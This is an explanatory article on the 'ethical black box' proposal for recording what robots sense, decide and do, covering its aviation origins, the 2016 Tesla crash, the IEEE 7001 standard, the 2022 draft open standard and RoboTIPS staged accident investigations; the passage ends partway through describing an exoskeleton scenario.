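# The ethical black box proposal for robots and autonomous systems

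## The 2017 argument for a flight recorder in every robot

An ethical black box is a device or software module that securely records time-stamped data on what a robot sensed, decided and did, so that people can investigate accidents. Its model is the flight data recorder, the crash-resistant unit that stores an aircraft's measurements. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, presented the idea in July 2017 at a robotics conference at the University of Surrey. Their paper, *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), proposed that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor data and relevant data on their internal status. A month later, Winfield (2017) wrote in a blog post with the same title that all robots should have the recorder as standard.

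The later work concentrates on machines that operate among people, such as care robots, robot toys and driverless cars. Winfield and Jirotka call all of these social robots, a broader use of the term than is usual in robotics. Taking the humanoid robot Pepper as an example, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, listed what a recorder should keep. Pepper has 25 sensors, including four microphones and two colour cameras, and 20 motors. The list covers:

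- compressed camera images, audio, accelerometer readings and touches on the screen
- the commands to the motors, and the positions that the joints actually reached
- the robot's speech and screen output
- battery level, the state of the internet connection, and the robot's position in the room
- high-level decisions, meaning the robot's choice of its next action, such as stopping or turning, as distinct from the motor commands that carry it out.

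Ideally, the recorder would store both the raw audio of a spoken command and the speech recogniser's transcript. An investigator could then tell whether the robot misrecognised the command or recognised it correctly but acted wrongly.

A note in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* cites a report that Google's self-driving car gathered nearly a gigabyte of data every second, or about 3.6 terabytes per hour of driving. A recorder in such a machine has to sample and compress the data and discard some of it.

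### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Flight data recorders came into use on larger aircraft in 1958. The early ones recorded navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and the pilots' control inputs, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Later models also recorded conditions inside and outside the aircraft, how its components were working, and autopilot settings such as the selected heading and altitude. A modern recorder logs more than 1,000 parameters. Cars and lorries have a simpler counterpart, the event data recorder.

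A recorder's storage is finite, so new data overwrite the oldest. Winfield and colleagues reported in 2020 that a flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's event data recorder as little as 30 seconds. Overwriting does little harm in an aircraft, because a crash usually stops the recording, but a robot may keep working after it has hurt someone. *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* (Winfield, 2019) describes an imagined case in which paramedics find an elderly woman on the floor and her care robot still wandering about. If the robot's recorder stored only a short period, it could overwrite the record of her fall before anyone switched the robot off.

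In aviation, investigators ask what happened, why it happened, and what has to change to stop it happening again, and they keep this work separate from assigning blame. Winfield and colleagues note that under European rules, the information investigators collect after a major air accident may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This is because pilots and engineers speak more openly when their words cannot be used against them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, also does not assign fault, and US law bars litigants from using its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages.

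### The steps of the argument

The argument for the recorder is that robots will have accidents, and investigators may be unable to find the cause without a record of what the robot sensed and decided. Unless the cause is known, nobody can establish who is responsible, and the public is unlikely to trust robots without that kind of transparency.

Few would dispute that robots will have some accidents, since they already have. Winfield and colleagues begin with Robert Williams, believed to be the first person killed by a robot, at a Ford casting plant in January 1979. They also cite a US count of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. They claim that social robots will have more accidents per robot deployed than industrial ones, and base this on the conditions in which the robots work. Factory robots work behind safety cages, in spaces laid out for them, with trained operators, whereas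 social robots work in constantly changing rooms, close to children and frail people who have had no training. Social robots can also do psychological harm, for instance by leading a lonely user to believe that the robot cares. The forecast is plausible and could be tested by counting accidents, but in 2020 there was almost no data. The only case the team could cite of a social robot injuring someone outside road traffic was a shopping mall security robot that bruised a child's leg, which they knew about from a newspaper report.

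The argument depends mostly on the claim that investigators need a record, and that claim has weakened over time. In August 2017 Winfield wrote that proper investigation would be "impossible" without the recorder. By 2019 this had become "more or less impossible", and by 2022 "difficult, if not impossible". The history of aviation supports the weaker versions. The first national air accident investigation agency dates from 1915, more than forty years before flight data recorders, and investigators in those decades did find causes using wreckage and witnesses. A robot's collision also leaves physical traces, but a decision inside its software may leave none, so there is good reason to think a log matters more for robots than it did for early aircraft. Researchers could test how much it matters by giving one team of investigators the log of an accident, withholding it from another team, and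 comparing their findings.

Deciding who is responsible for an accident is partly a conceptual question, even once its causes are known. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), which Winfield co-wrote, says that without transparency it becomes very difficult to understand who is responsible when a machine misbehaves. A footnote adds that transparency and accountability are not the same thing. Someone still has to act on what the log reveals. The law can also sometimes settle who bears the cost of an accident without an explanation of the robot's decision. Strict liability, for example, makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was at fault.

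Winfield and Jirotka describe the recorder as essential to establishing "accountability and responsibility", whereas aviation keeps its investigations useful by separating them from liability. RoboTIPS, the project that later developed the recorder, kept both aims: Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute, in *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, gives the purpose as ensuring accountability and allowing developers to learn from errors. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* predicts that lawyers and expert witnesses will need the recorder's data. The two aims can conflict, because a manufacturer who expects the log to be used in court has a motive to record as little as the rules allow. Air law addresses this by restricting how the evidence can be used, and a robot recorder meant for learning would probably need similar protection.

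The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a recorder would build trust. Winfield and Jirotka (2018) argue in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* that people trust airliners partly because the industry has strict safety certification and, when things go wrong, robust and publicly visible investigations. That is reasonable, but a recorder is only one part of such a system, and airliners also have an outstanding safety record, which might account for most of the trust. The survey figures in the same paper do not isolate the effect of transparency either. Across Europe, the share of people with a positive view of robots and autonomous systems fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. In the later survey, it was 82% among people who had experience with robots and 60% among those who had none. Familiarity may therefore matter a good deal,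 though people who already like robots may also be more likely to seek them out. A direct test would measure whether people trust a robot more when they know it has a recorder.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* uses a then-recent fatal car crash as an example. On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a lorry's trailer as the lorry turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, the impact sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was controlling speed and steering. The paper's references include a newspaper report of the crash, the US road safety regulator's findings, and a Guardian article whose headline called those findings a missed opportunity.

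The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration used data stored by the car to establish that Autopilot was on, that the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver took no action to avoid the collision. Its report closing the case, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), also gives the driver's last recorded action, which was to raise the set speed to 74 miles per hour, in a 65 zone, less than two minutes before impact. A motorist following the lorry later told investigators what the vehicles did, but no bystander could have told them which systems were switched on inside the car.

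Other findings needed more than the log. NHTSA reconstructed the crash and calculated that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. The log showed that the brakes did not engage, but to explain why, NHTSA staff had to study how the system was built. The car would brake automatically only if its radar and its camera both identified a hazard. The camera software was trained to recognise vehicles from images of their rear ends, and it could not reliably classify the side of a trailer as a target. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen other carmakers, and none reported a system designed to brake for crossing traffic.

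The data also did not settle who should be held responsible for the death. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect, though it said this did not mean that none existed. Eight months later, after Winfield and Jirotka had published, the NTSB concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash by letting the driver disengage from the road for long periods. Both agencies used the car's data, but they differed over what to expect of a system that a driver is supposed to supervise.

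The Tesla had no event data recorder of the kind described in US federal rules, according to a passage reproduced by Electronic Design. Those rules specified what such a recorder must store but did not require manufacturers to install one. The data came from the car's control unit, in Tesla's own format. Winfield and colleagues observe that investigators of such crashes have needed the manufacturer's help to access proprietary logs. Outsiders can have even less access. NHTSA used Tesla's mileage and airbag data to assess whether Autopilot reduced crashes, and a commentator on Robohub, a robotics website, complained that both the company and the agency had withheld those data from the public. The crash is therefore a better argument for a standard recorder with guaranteed access than for logging alone.

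### What "ethical" and "black box" mean

The word "ethical" in the name refers to the duty to install the recorder. The device stores ordinary operational data and does not judge whether a robot behaved morally. A footnote in the 2020 paper explains that the box is ethical "because it would be unethical not to have one", and the 2022 paper says that deploying social robots without it would be irresponsible. In 2018, Winfield and Jirotka gave a slightly different reason, that the recorder would support the ethical governance of these systems.

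Some experimental robots have an "ethical governor", a process that predicts the consequences of possible actions and checks them against explicit ethical rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a paper about machines that follow such rules, proposes that the recorder in these robots also log the governor's internal states, so that an investigator can see how the robot reached a bad choice. Most robots have no ethical governor, but the recorder's name has still led some readers to interpret it in moral terms. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for AI developers, adopts the idea but calls the design challenging because "ethical metrics" must first be identified. The recorder Winfield and Jirotka describe does not require such metrics.

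"Black box" has two nearly opposite meanings. In the Royal Air Force of the late 1940s it was slang for navigational instruments, then for any apparatus in a sealed container, and from the mid-1960s mainly for the flight data recorder. In AI it means a system whose workings nobody can readily inspect, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Winfield and Jirotka warn against confusing the two. A recorder can save a neural network's inputs and outputs, but how the network got from one to the other may stay obscure. Winfield and Jirotka accepted this limit in 2018, writing that the recorder would "greatly facilitate (although not guarantee)" the discovery of why a robot made a decision.

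Press coverage was less careful about what the box would do. The Guardian reported on the paper in 2017, and the technology site Futurism described the data logger as a device that explains a robot's decisions, in an article titled *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box" That Explains Their Decision-Making*. Explanation is a separate function that would have to be built on top of the log.

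### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Aircraft are few and expensive, trained crews fly them, and an official investigator examines serious crashes. None of this is true of a robot in someone's kitchen. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* adds that an aircraft keeps to a strictly defined corridor, and that a malfunction in the air can kill hundreds of people, while an error on the road need not kill anyone. Such high stakes justify months of expert work on a single crash, but few people would pay for that work after a robot bruised a child's leg. A recorder in a care robot also raises a privacy problem, because it would store sound and pictures from someone's home rather than from a workplace like a cockpit. The same paper leaves the protection of that data to future research.

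For small accidents, hospitals may be a closer comparison than airlines. Staff in the English National Health Service report more than two million safety incidents a year, according to Winfield and colleagues. In both healthcare and aviation, organisations conduct most investigations themselves, often within days or weeks, and include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. A care home with several robots could investigate accidents this way, but the comparison is weakest for a family with one robot toy, which could not.

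Winfield and Jirotka want robotics to resemble aviation, but do not claim that it already does. In 2018 they suggested that driverless cars should have a regulator like the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and an equivalent of its Air Accidents Investigation Branch. In 2020 there was still no such branch for social robots, and the owner of a robot that had caused an injury might have been able to call only its manufacturer. In 2019 Winfield had already objected to this dependence on the manufacturer's goodwill and called for a law requiring a standard recorder in all robots and some AI systems. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* had asked for recorders to be mandatory only in driverless cars.

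A law requiring recorders in robots would compel manufacturers who see no reason to keep logs, but it would not provide trained investigators or determine who may read the data. Legislators would also need a technical specification to cite, and one design is unlikely to suit every machine. Winfield and Jirotka expected separate industry standards for driverless vehicles, drones and other kinds of robot, with certification to check that each recorder met the relevant standard.

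## Turning the proposal into standards, 2017 to 2022

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, approved a project to develop a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems on December 7, 2016, seven months before Winfield and Jirotka presented their paper at the Surrey conference. Winfield chaired the working group. According to IEEE (2022), its board approved the resulting standard, IEEE 7001, on December 8, 2021, and IEEE published it on March 4, 2022.

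The standard and the recorder proposal developed side by side. IEEE says in the standard's introduction that it set up the working group in response to a recommendation in its own report, *Ethically Aligned Design*, so the 2017 paper did not prompt the project. The group's description of its task, reproduced on the standards website StandICT.eu, suggests storing sensor and internal state data securely in something comparable to a flight data recorder. The 2017 paper had some influence later, when *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes the draft standard, cited it for an outline of what a robot's data logger needs.

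### The IEEE 7001 transparency standard

IEEE 7001 applies to robots and to software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis systems. It divides the people who need information about a system into five groups:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certification agencies
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses.

Each group has its own scale of transparency levels, from 0 (none) to 5, because someone who lives with a care robot needs different information from the engineer who certifies it. Every level above 0 describes a property, and an assessor checks only whether the system demonstrably has it. For users, level 1 is a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 3 is a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" The working group chose level 1 requirements that well-designed systems could already meet.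 It intended the higher levels to challenge designers, and some of those levels depended on unfinished research.

The levels for accident investigators, as they apply to robots, are:

| Level | What investigators get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that captures and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A data logger that stores sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs with the date and time |
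| 3 | A logger that follows an existing open or industry standard and also stores high-level decisions |
| 4 | A logger that also stores the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools from the robot's designers that help investigators visualise the log |

These levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 3 also meets levels 1 and 2. Winfield and colleagues thought level 2 would be easy to build, although few robots had it. Level 3 was harder because in 2021 there was no logging standard for robots in general, only a closed one for event data recorders in cars. Level 4 needs access to the internal processes of the control software, which a robot's programming interface does not normally provide. An outside company could probably add a level 2 logger to someone else's robot, but for level 4 it would usually need the manufacturer's help.

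A robot does not always need the highest level. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company, nextVac, that makes vacuum cleaning robots for homes and wants to sell a new model to hospitals, clinics and care homes. In its specification, the company sets level 3 for accident investigators and considers levels 4 and 5 unnecessary because the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn. Omitting level 4 is reasonable, since an investigator who sees that such a simple robot stopped can probably work out why from its sensor readings. The case for omitting level 5 is weaker, because an investigator with no background in robotics might want a tool for viewing the log of even a simple machine.

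The nextVac specification also rules out recording any personal data. This is hard to reconcile with level 1, which the robot must also meet, because a recording of a robot's surroundings in a hospital corridor will normally include people. The company could use distance sensors instead of a camera, but the log might then show that something had moved into the robot's path without showing whether it was a patient or a trolley.

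A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. A robot with a suitable user manual could therefore comply without having a recorder. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading, and want manufacturers to state the level for each group. They recommend deciding which levels a system needs through an ethical risk assessment, which covers psychological and social harms as well as physical ones. The standard describes the recorder's functions only in very general terms, because the same definitions have to cover every kind of autonomous system, and it does not include instructions for building one.

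Winfield and colleagues hoped that more specific versions, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, would follow for fields such as driverless vehicles and healthcare. They proposed judging the standard's success by whether these versions appeared and whether it was used on real systems. Neither has clearly happened. In late 2025 IEEE listed no active projects for the working group, and in August 2026 a catalogue of technical standards still listed IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) as the current edition. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the standard as a way to assess existing systems or specify new ones, and the survey *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) cites it. But there appears to be no published assessment of a real robot against the standard, and both worked examples in the 2021 paper, the cleaning robot and a talking teddy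 bear, are fictional.

### Prototypes

RoboTIPS worked towards a more detailed specification by building recorders. In February 2021 Winfield described a first version, written in Python, in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2*. It was meant to be a generic module that engineers could adapt to any robot by changing the list of data to save and the function that fetches those data. The list begins with the robot's type, version and serial number and continues with fields from a standard menu.

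For the e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot, the list contained two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code. Code 2, for example, might mean "turn left". A programmer could add a number for the angle, such as 40 degrees, and a reason, such as avoiding an obstacle on the right. Data would flow only from the robot's controller to the recorder, so that the recorder could not interfere with the robot.

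The first test used a simulated e-puck because Winfield was working from home during a pandemic lockdown and had no access to the real ones in the laboratory. As Winfield reports in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021), the robot followed a black line and steered around two obstacles, a potted plant and a group of three cylinders. The recorder requested data once a second, and the simulator returned 16 numbers: the robot's clock time, two wheel angles, two motor commands, three line sensor readings and eight infrared sensor readings.

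The test showed that the module could collect and timestamp live data. However, the 16 numbers did not include a decision code. The robot had two behaviours, following the line and following a wall, and an investigator would have had to infer from the sensor and motor data when it switched between them. That is easy with two behaviours but would be much harder with a care robot that has dozens. On the IEEE scale, a log like this would reach level 2 at most.

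The recorder also had to send the robot a short message to request each set of data, so communication was not entirely one-way. Winfield thought that a recorder built into a robot would probably read data more directly, for instance from memory it shares with the controller. A recorder on a local server or in the cloud would send requests over a network, as in the test. It would survive damage to the robot, but a lost connection would leave a gap in the log, possibly at the moment of an accident.

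RoboTIPS built several recorders, including one for MIRO, a small animal-like robot. Winfield planned to publish the specification and the model code as open source once the team had fully tested them.

### The 2022 draft open standard

The team presented its open standard to UK parliamentarians three months before it announced the draft to the public. On February 9, 2022, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics, an informal group of members of both Houses, held a roundtable with RoboTIPS. Lord Holmes of Richmond chaired it, and the speakers were Jirotka, Winfield and Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chaired a similar group on AI. According to Policy Connect, which helped organise the event, they discussed transparency, a policy road map and the first steps government should take. The Responsible Technology Institute says the standard was open in order to attract suggestions for improvement.

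Daniel Zeichner MP and Eve Lugg of Policy Connect followed up with a newspaper article. Policy Connect's notice of the article, *What can partygate teach us about robots?*, described the recorder as helping robots explain their decisions and so promoting ethical decision-making. This overstates what a data logger can do. All-party groups cannot make law, and neither organiser reported any commitment from the government.

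In May 2022, Winfield announced version 0.1 of the draft in *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, published on Robohub. Anyone may read an open standard and build to it without paying a fee. Winfield expected a common format to help investigators, give designers useful data for debugging, and encourage manufacturers to sell general-purpose recorders. He called the draft incomplete because it covered only which data a recorder should save and in what format.

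Under the draft, data flow one way into the recorder, and new records overwrite the oldest. The log has three types of record:

- a metadata record, which identifies the robot and who is responsible for it
- a record about the log itself, including the dates and times it covers
- robot data records, which hold what the robot sensed, decided and did.

Each robot data record begins with its size, date and time and ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents. In between, the manufacturer can include optional fields, such as the battery level, the motors' target and actual positions, touch and infrared readings, sound clips, camera images, the user's commands and the robot's replies. A decision field holds a four-digit code for the robot's next action and, if available, a reason.

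The draft includes a sample record from a wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. The sixth and seventh sensors read 0.23 and 0.15, and the others read 0.05. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". According to a comment beside it, the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. An investigator could use such a record to check whether the sensor readings supported the decision.

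The explanatory comment is not part of the record, however, and the draft lets the manufacturer or operator decide what each code means. An investigator with only the log would see 0020 and might not know that it meant "turn left". The standard would therefore reduce but not end investigators' dependence on manufacturers, which was a problem in the Tesla case. A later version could fix this by requiring each log to include a list of its codes and their meanings.

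Because the decision field is optional, a recorder could follow the draft and still fall short of level 3 of IEEE 7001, which requires high-level decisions to be recorded. Manufacturers that include the field may still leave out the reason for each decision. A robot that follows written rules can log the rule it applied, but one controlled by a neural network may have no comparable reason to log, and a reason its software composed afterwards could be wrong.

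### Storage and sampling

The draft suggests saving motor and short-range sensor data every 2 seconds, camera images every 10 seconds or less often, and user commands whenever they occur. In its sample log, each image takes up 307,200 bytes. The format stores images as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte and so doubles their size. One image every 10 seconds is 8,640 a day, which gives:

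307,200 bytes × 2 × 8,640 = about 5.3 gigabytes a day.

A 64-gigabyte memory card would fill up in 12 days. Storing the images as ordinary binary data would halve the total, and compression should reduce it further. The draft intends the field for JPEG, a compressed format, but the figure of 307,200 looks like the size of an uncompressed greyscale picture, because it is exactly the number of pixels in a 640 by 480 image.

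The other data take up little space. The sample record of wheel angles and infrared readings is about 250 characters long, so saving one every 2 seconds takes up roughly 11 megabytes a day.

That makes the 2-second interval hard to justify for faster robots. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 metres between motor records and 10 metres between images. Just after one record, it could detect someone's foot half a metre ahead, brake too late, hit the foot and back away before the next record. The log would show the robot moving normally and then, 2 seconds later, standing nearby. The wheel angles would show the net movement between records, but not how fast the robot was going when it hit the foot or whether it had started to brake.

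Manufacturers could choose a shorter interval, since the draft offers 2 seconds only as a possible default. Ten records a second would reduce the gap to 10 centimetres and use about 216 megabytes a day, roughly 4% of the space the images take up. The robot could also log each decision immediately, as the draft proposes for user commands.

### Integrity of the log

The checksum lets an investigator detect accidental damage. If a fault changes part of a record, recalculating the checksum will give a different result from the stored one. The checksum gives no real protection against deliberate changes. The draft uses a non-cryptographic hash, a quick calculation that needs no secret key, so anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match. This would matter if a manufacturer or operator that might be liable for the accident held the log.

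Well-known methods could close the gap. The recorder could sign each record with a secret key that neither the owner nor the manufacturer can extract. It could also include a cryptographic hash of the previous record in each new one, so that altering a record would break its link to the next. Someone could still rebuild the chain after making a change, unless the recorder regularly sent the latest hash to an independent body.

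The draft's details also need correcting. A 64-bit hash takes 16 hexadecimal characters, but the checksum field has room for only 8. The format for infrared readings allows a two-digit sensor number and a whole-number reading up to 999, but the sample record has three-digit sensor numbers and decimal readings. In the sample log, a command to run has the same time stamp as an earlier command to halt, although the records between them span about 11 seconds. Software that followed the written definitions exactly would reject the draft's own example, though errors like these are normal in a first draft.

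Using the log for explanations creates a more basic conflict. Winfield's team suggest that the log could also help a robot answer a user who asks why it did something, and RoboTIPS planned to generate explanations this way. To answer, the robot has to read its own log, which sends data from the recorder back to the robot and, the team admit, breaks the one-way rule. A fault in the recorder might then affect how the robot behaves. A separate program could avoid the problem by reading a copy of the log and answering the user on a phone or tablet.

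Such answers would also be less reliable evidence than the log. Winfield and colleagues report that members of the IEEE working group disagreed over whether a system should supply explanations as well as plain data, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce bias or errors.

### Recording in people's homes

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* had left open how to protect privacy and what a recorder should store, how often and over what period. The draft gives provisional answers on content and frequency. Privacy is harder because the most useful evidence is often the most intrusive. At the draft's suggested rate, a 64-gigabyte card in a care robot would hold more than 100,000 pictures of someone's home, possibly with sound clips. A related Oxford project planned to log conversations between people and robots. According to the Responsible Technology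 Institute, the project would take account of the speaker's age, gender, regional dialect and socioeconomic status.

Winfield and colleagues discuss several ways to protect privacy in their paper on the IEEE standard. The simplest is to record no personal data, as in the cleaning robot. This suits a machine whose accidents are mostly collisions, but a care robot's accident may depend on what its user said or whether she had fallen, and a log without sound or pictures might miss both. Encryption, which the paper discusses for medical data, protects a log from outsiders but not from whoever holds the key. For bystanders, the standard relies on warnings and information about what a robot records. A visitor can read such a notice and leave, but a resident with dementia may not understand it.

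The fictional teddy bear comes with a manual that shows parents how to protect it from hackers and check that personal data have been deleted. Parents should have that control over recordings of their child. But an owner who can delete the data can also delete evidence of an accident, including one the owner caused.

A compromise would be to keep pictures and sound for a few hours, keep the other data for weeks, and lock everything when the robot detects a collision or a fall. This would remove most of the intrusion while losing little that investigators need in ordinary cases. It would fail when the robot doesn't notice that something is wrong, as with the imagined care robot that wanders about while its owner lies on the floor. A button that a neighbour or paramedic could press to lock the log would cover some of those cases.

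Winfield promised in May 2022 that the team would extend the specification and publish further versions. No second draft had been announced on his blog by February 2025 or on the RoboTIPS news page by March 2025, and none appears to have come out since. Winfield was still discussing transparency standards in Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026). A manufacturer that wants to reach level 3 for accident investigators still has only version 0.1 to work from, unless its own industry has a logging standard.

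## Testing the recorder in staged robot accidents, 2019 to 2025

RoboTIPS set out to test the recorder together with the procedures investigators would need to use it. The project ran from March 2019 to February 2024. According to RoboTIPS's *Project information*, it was a fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder, to Jirotka, with Winfield as co-investigator. At the launch, Winfield announced plans for three staged accidents. Volunteers would act out each one, and other people who did not know the script would investigate it.

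### The 2020 framework

Winfield and colleagues published a method for these investigations in 2020. It keeps the three questions used in aviation investigations: what happened, why, and what has to change. Investigators collect witness statements, the robot's log, physical evidence and information about the setting. They then establish the facts, draw conclusions and recommend remedies. Since witnesses can be wrong, investigators should look for forensic evidence to support any causal claim that rests on testimony.

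The framework answers the second question with why-because analysis, a method developed by Peter Ladkin and others. Investigators place the accident at the top of a graph and work downwards, linking each event to whatever led to it. They include "unevents", things that should have happened but did not, such as an alarm that never sounded. They test each link by asking whether the effect would still have occurred without the supposed cause, and reject the link if it would.

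The proposed team has five members. Three are independent: a lead investigator, an expert on how people interact with robots, and an expert on robot hardware and software. The other two are a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer. A child psychologist or a medical specialist could join if needed.

### Rose's fall

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with a fuller version of the imagined case of the elderly woman on the floor and her wandering care robot. The woman, Rose, lives in a retirement complex. She climbs on a chair to reach a high kitchen cupboard, slips and cannot get up. The robot is supposed to detect falls and call for help, but it does not, and a neighbour finds her some time later. Rose recovers but remembers nothing after the fall.

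The robot's log covers the previous 24 hours. It shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home hub, a device that links the robot to sensors around the flat and lets it send alerts. The connection was down around the time Rose fell. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection several times, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. Its camera and other navigation sensors were producing faulty data. The log has no record of the fall.

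Witnesses supply much of the missing information. The cleaner says she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant every week, as the complex requires, and this almost certainly damaged the sensors. Rose had not put on her fall alarm bracelet that day. Her condition when the paramedics arrived suggests that her voice was too weak for the robot to hear from more than two metres away.

The investigators conclude that there were two accidents. The first was the fall, which the robot did not cause. The second was the failure to raise the alarm. The robot had four ways of finding out that Rose needed help, and all of them failed:

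| How the robot could have found out | Why it did not |
|---|---|
| Rose calls out | The robot was too far away, probably because without the hub it did not know where she was |
| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had damaged them |
| Sensors around the flat detect the fall | Their data reach the robot only through the hub |
| Rose's bracelet sends a signal | She was not wearing it, and its signal also goes through the hub |

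Even if the robot had heard Rose or seen her fall, it could not have alerted anyone, because it also needed the hub to send the alarm.

The damaged sensors help to explain why the robot did not notice the fall, but they fail the counterfactual test as a cause of the missing alarm. If the cleaner had never used disinfectant and everything else had stayed the same, the robot might have detected the fall, but Rose would still have lain on the floor until her neighbour arrived. The forgotten bracelet fails the test too. A working hub connection would probably have been enough on its own to raise the alarm, since the flat's sensors could have reported the fall and the robot could have called for help.

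The damaged sensors still matter. The first recommendation in the case is to give the robot a backup connection through the mobile phone network. With that backup and the same damaged sensors, the robot could have sent an alarm but probably would not have detected the need for one, because it still would not have received the data from the flat's sensors. Investigators should test combinations of factors as well as single ones, because testing one at a time can miss a fault that matters only once another is repaired. In Rose's case, they could reasonably call the damaged sensors a safety weakness without calling them a cause of the missing alarm.

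The second recommendation is for the robot to report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose. This might have prevented the second accident, because the connection had been failing on and off for up to a day. The others, in order of priority, are to let the hub make emergency calls by landline, improve the robot's microphones, have the robot remind Rose to wear her bracelet, and advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot. The last is aimed at the wrong person, because the cleaner was following the complex's infection control rules. The complex would have to change those rules, or the manufacturer would have to build a robot that tolerates disinfectant.

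Members of the proposed team would also have conflicts of interest in this case. The manager would judge her own complex's cleaning rules, and the manufacturer's engineer would judge the company's design, which sent every alarm through one device. Investigators need information from both, but can interview them as witnesses instead. In RoboTIPS's staged accidents, volunteers playing a manager or a manufacturer's representative answered questions but did not sit on the investigating team.

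### Witnesses and the first staged accidents

Winfield and colleagues wrote both the evidence in Rose's case and its solution, so the case cannot show whether real investigators would succeed. The first experiment dealt only with witnesses. In November 2020, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues interviewed 22 people individually by video call (*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, 2021). Each participant played Rose's 70-year-old neighbour while a researcher narrated the story and showed drawings of the scenes. Participants decided what to do when Rose did not answer the door, and again when they saw her on the floor. If they spoke to her robot, it replied only that it could not connect to the internet and needed help. The researcher then asked them to recall what they had seen and done, as if the manager of the complex were questioning them the next day.

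All the participants tried to get medical help for Rose, and all but three mentioned her robot without prompting when they described the scene or decided what to do. Yet several did not recall the robot speaking or moving closer, even when the researcher asked them directly a few minutes later. This is a reason to log a robot's speech and movements, but the evidence is limited. Webb and colleagues do not say how many people forgot, and they suggest some may have left out details that seemed too mundane to mention. The participants also heard a researcher read out the robot's words, which may be easier to forget than hearing a robot say them in the same room.

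Still drawings were a poor way to show a moving robot. In the original scenario, Rose's robot moves back and forth near her and she has bruises on her legs, which suggests it may have hit her. The team largely dropped this from the interviews, and only two participants raised the possibility of a collision.

RoboTIPS physically staged the accident in a pilot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in April 2022, using a Pepper robot. Winfield reported on his blog that five male colleagues played the parts, so Rose was renamed Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole scenario. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the robot and the scene, read the log and interviewed all five men. They correctly worked out the robot's role. Winfield did not publish their findings in detail because the team planned to repeat the accident with new volunteers.

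The investigators may have known something about the case beforehand, although Winfield says that they had no prior knowledge of the circumstances. The outline of Rose's case had been in print since 2020, and the team had also used it in a podcast and an online event. Both investigators, Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman, have work listed in RoboTIPS's *Publications and useful links*, and Grieman had published an article on investigating robot accidents two weeks before the pilot. The team could have changed the cause of the accident for the pilot, but Winfield does not say whether it did.

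In July 2022 the team ran the full version, again with Pepper and five volunteers. One investigator was an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. RoboTIPS announced that these investigators had also correctly deduced the robot's role, and promised a full report in an open-access journal. Its publications list, which extends to 2025, includes no such report. It is encouraging that two teams reached the right answer, but without the details nobody outside the project can tell how difficult the problem was or how much the log helped.

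### The exoskeleton accident

The best-documented trial took place in February 2024. RoboTIPS had planned a scenario with a driverless car but instead used an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to lift heavy objects. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a 6.2-kilogram device that powers the wearer's elbows in response to electrical activity in the arm muscles.

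In the scenario, a warehouse worker named Paul gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, while wearing the exoskeleton. Mike falls and hurts his back. He says Paul used the machine's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Against his manager's advice, Paul goes back to lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and prevented him from protecting his face. The manager suspects that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

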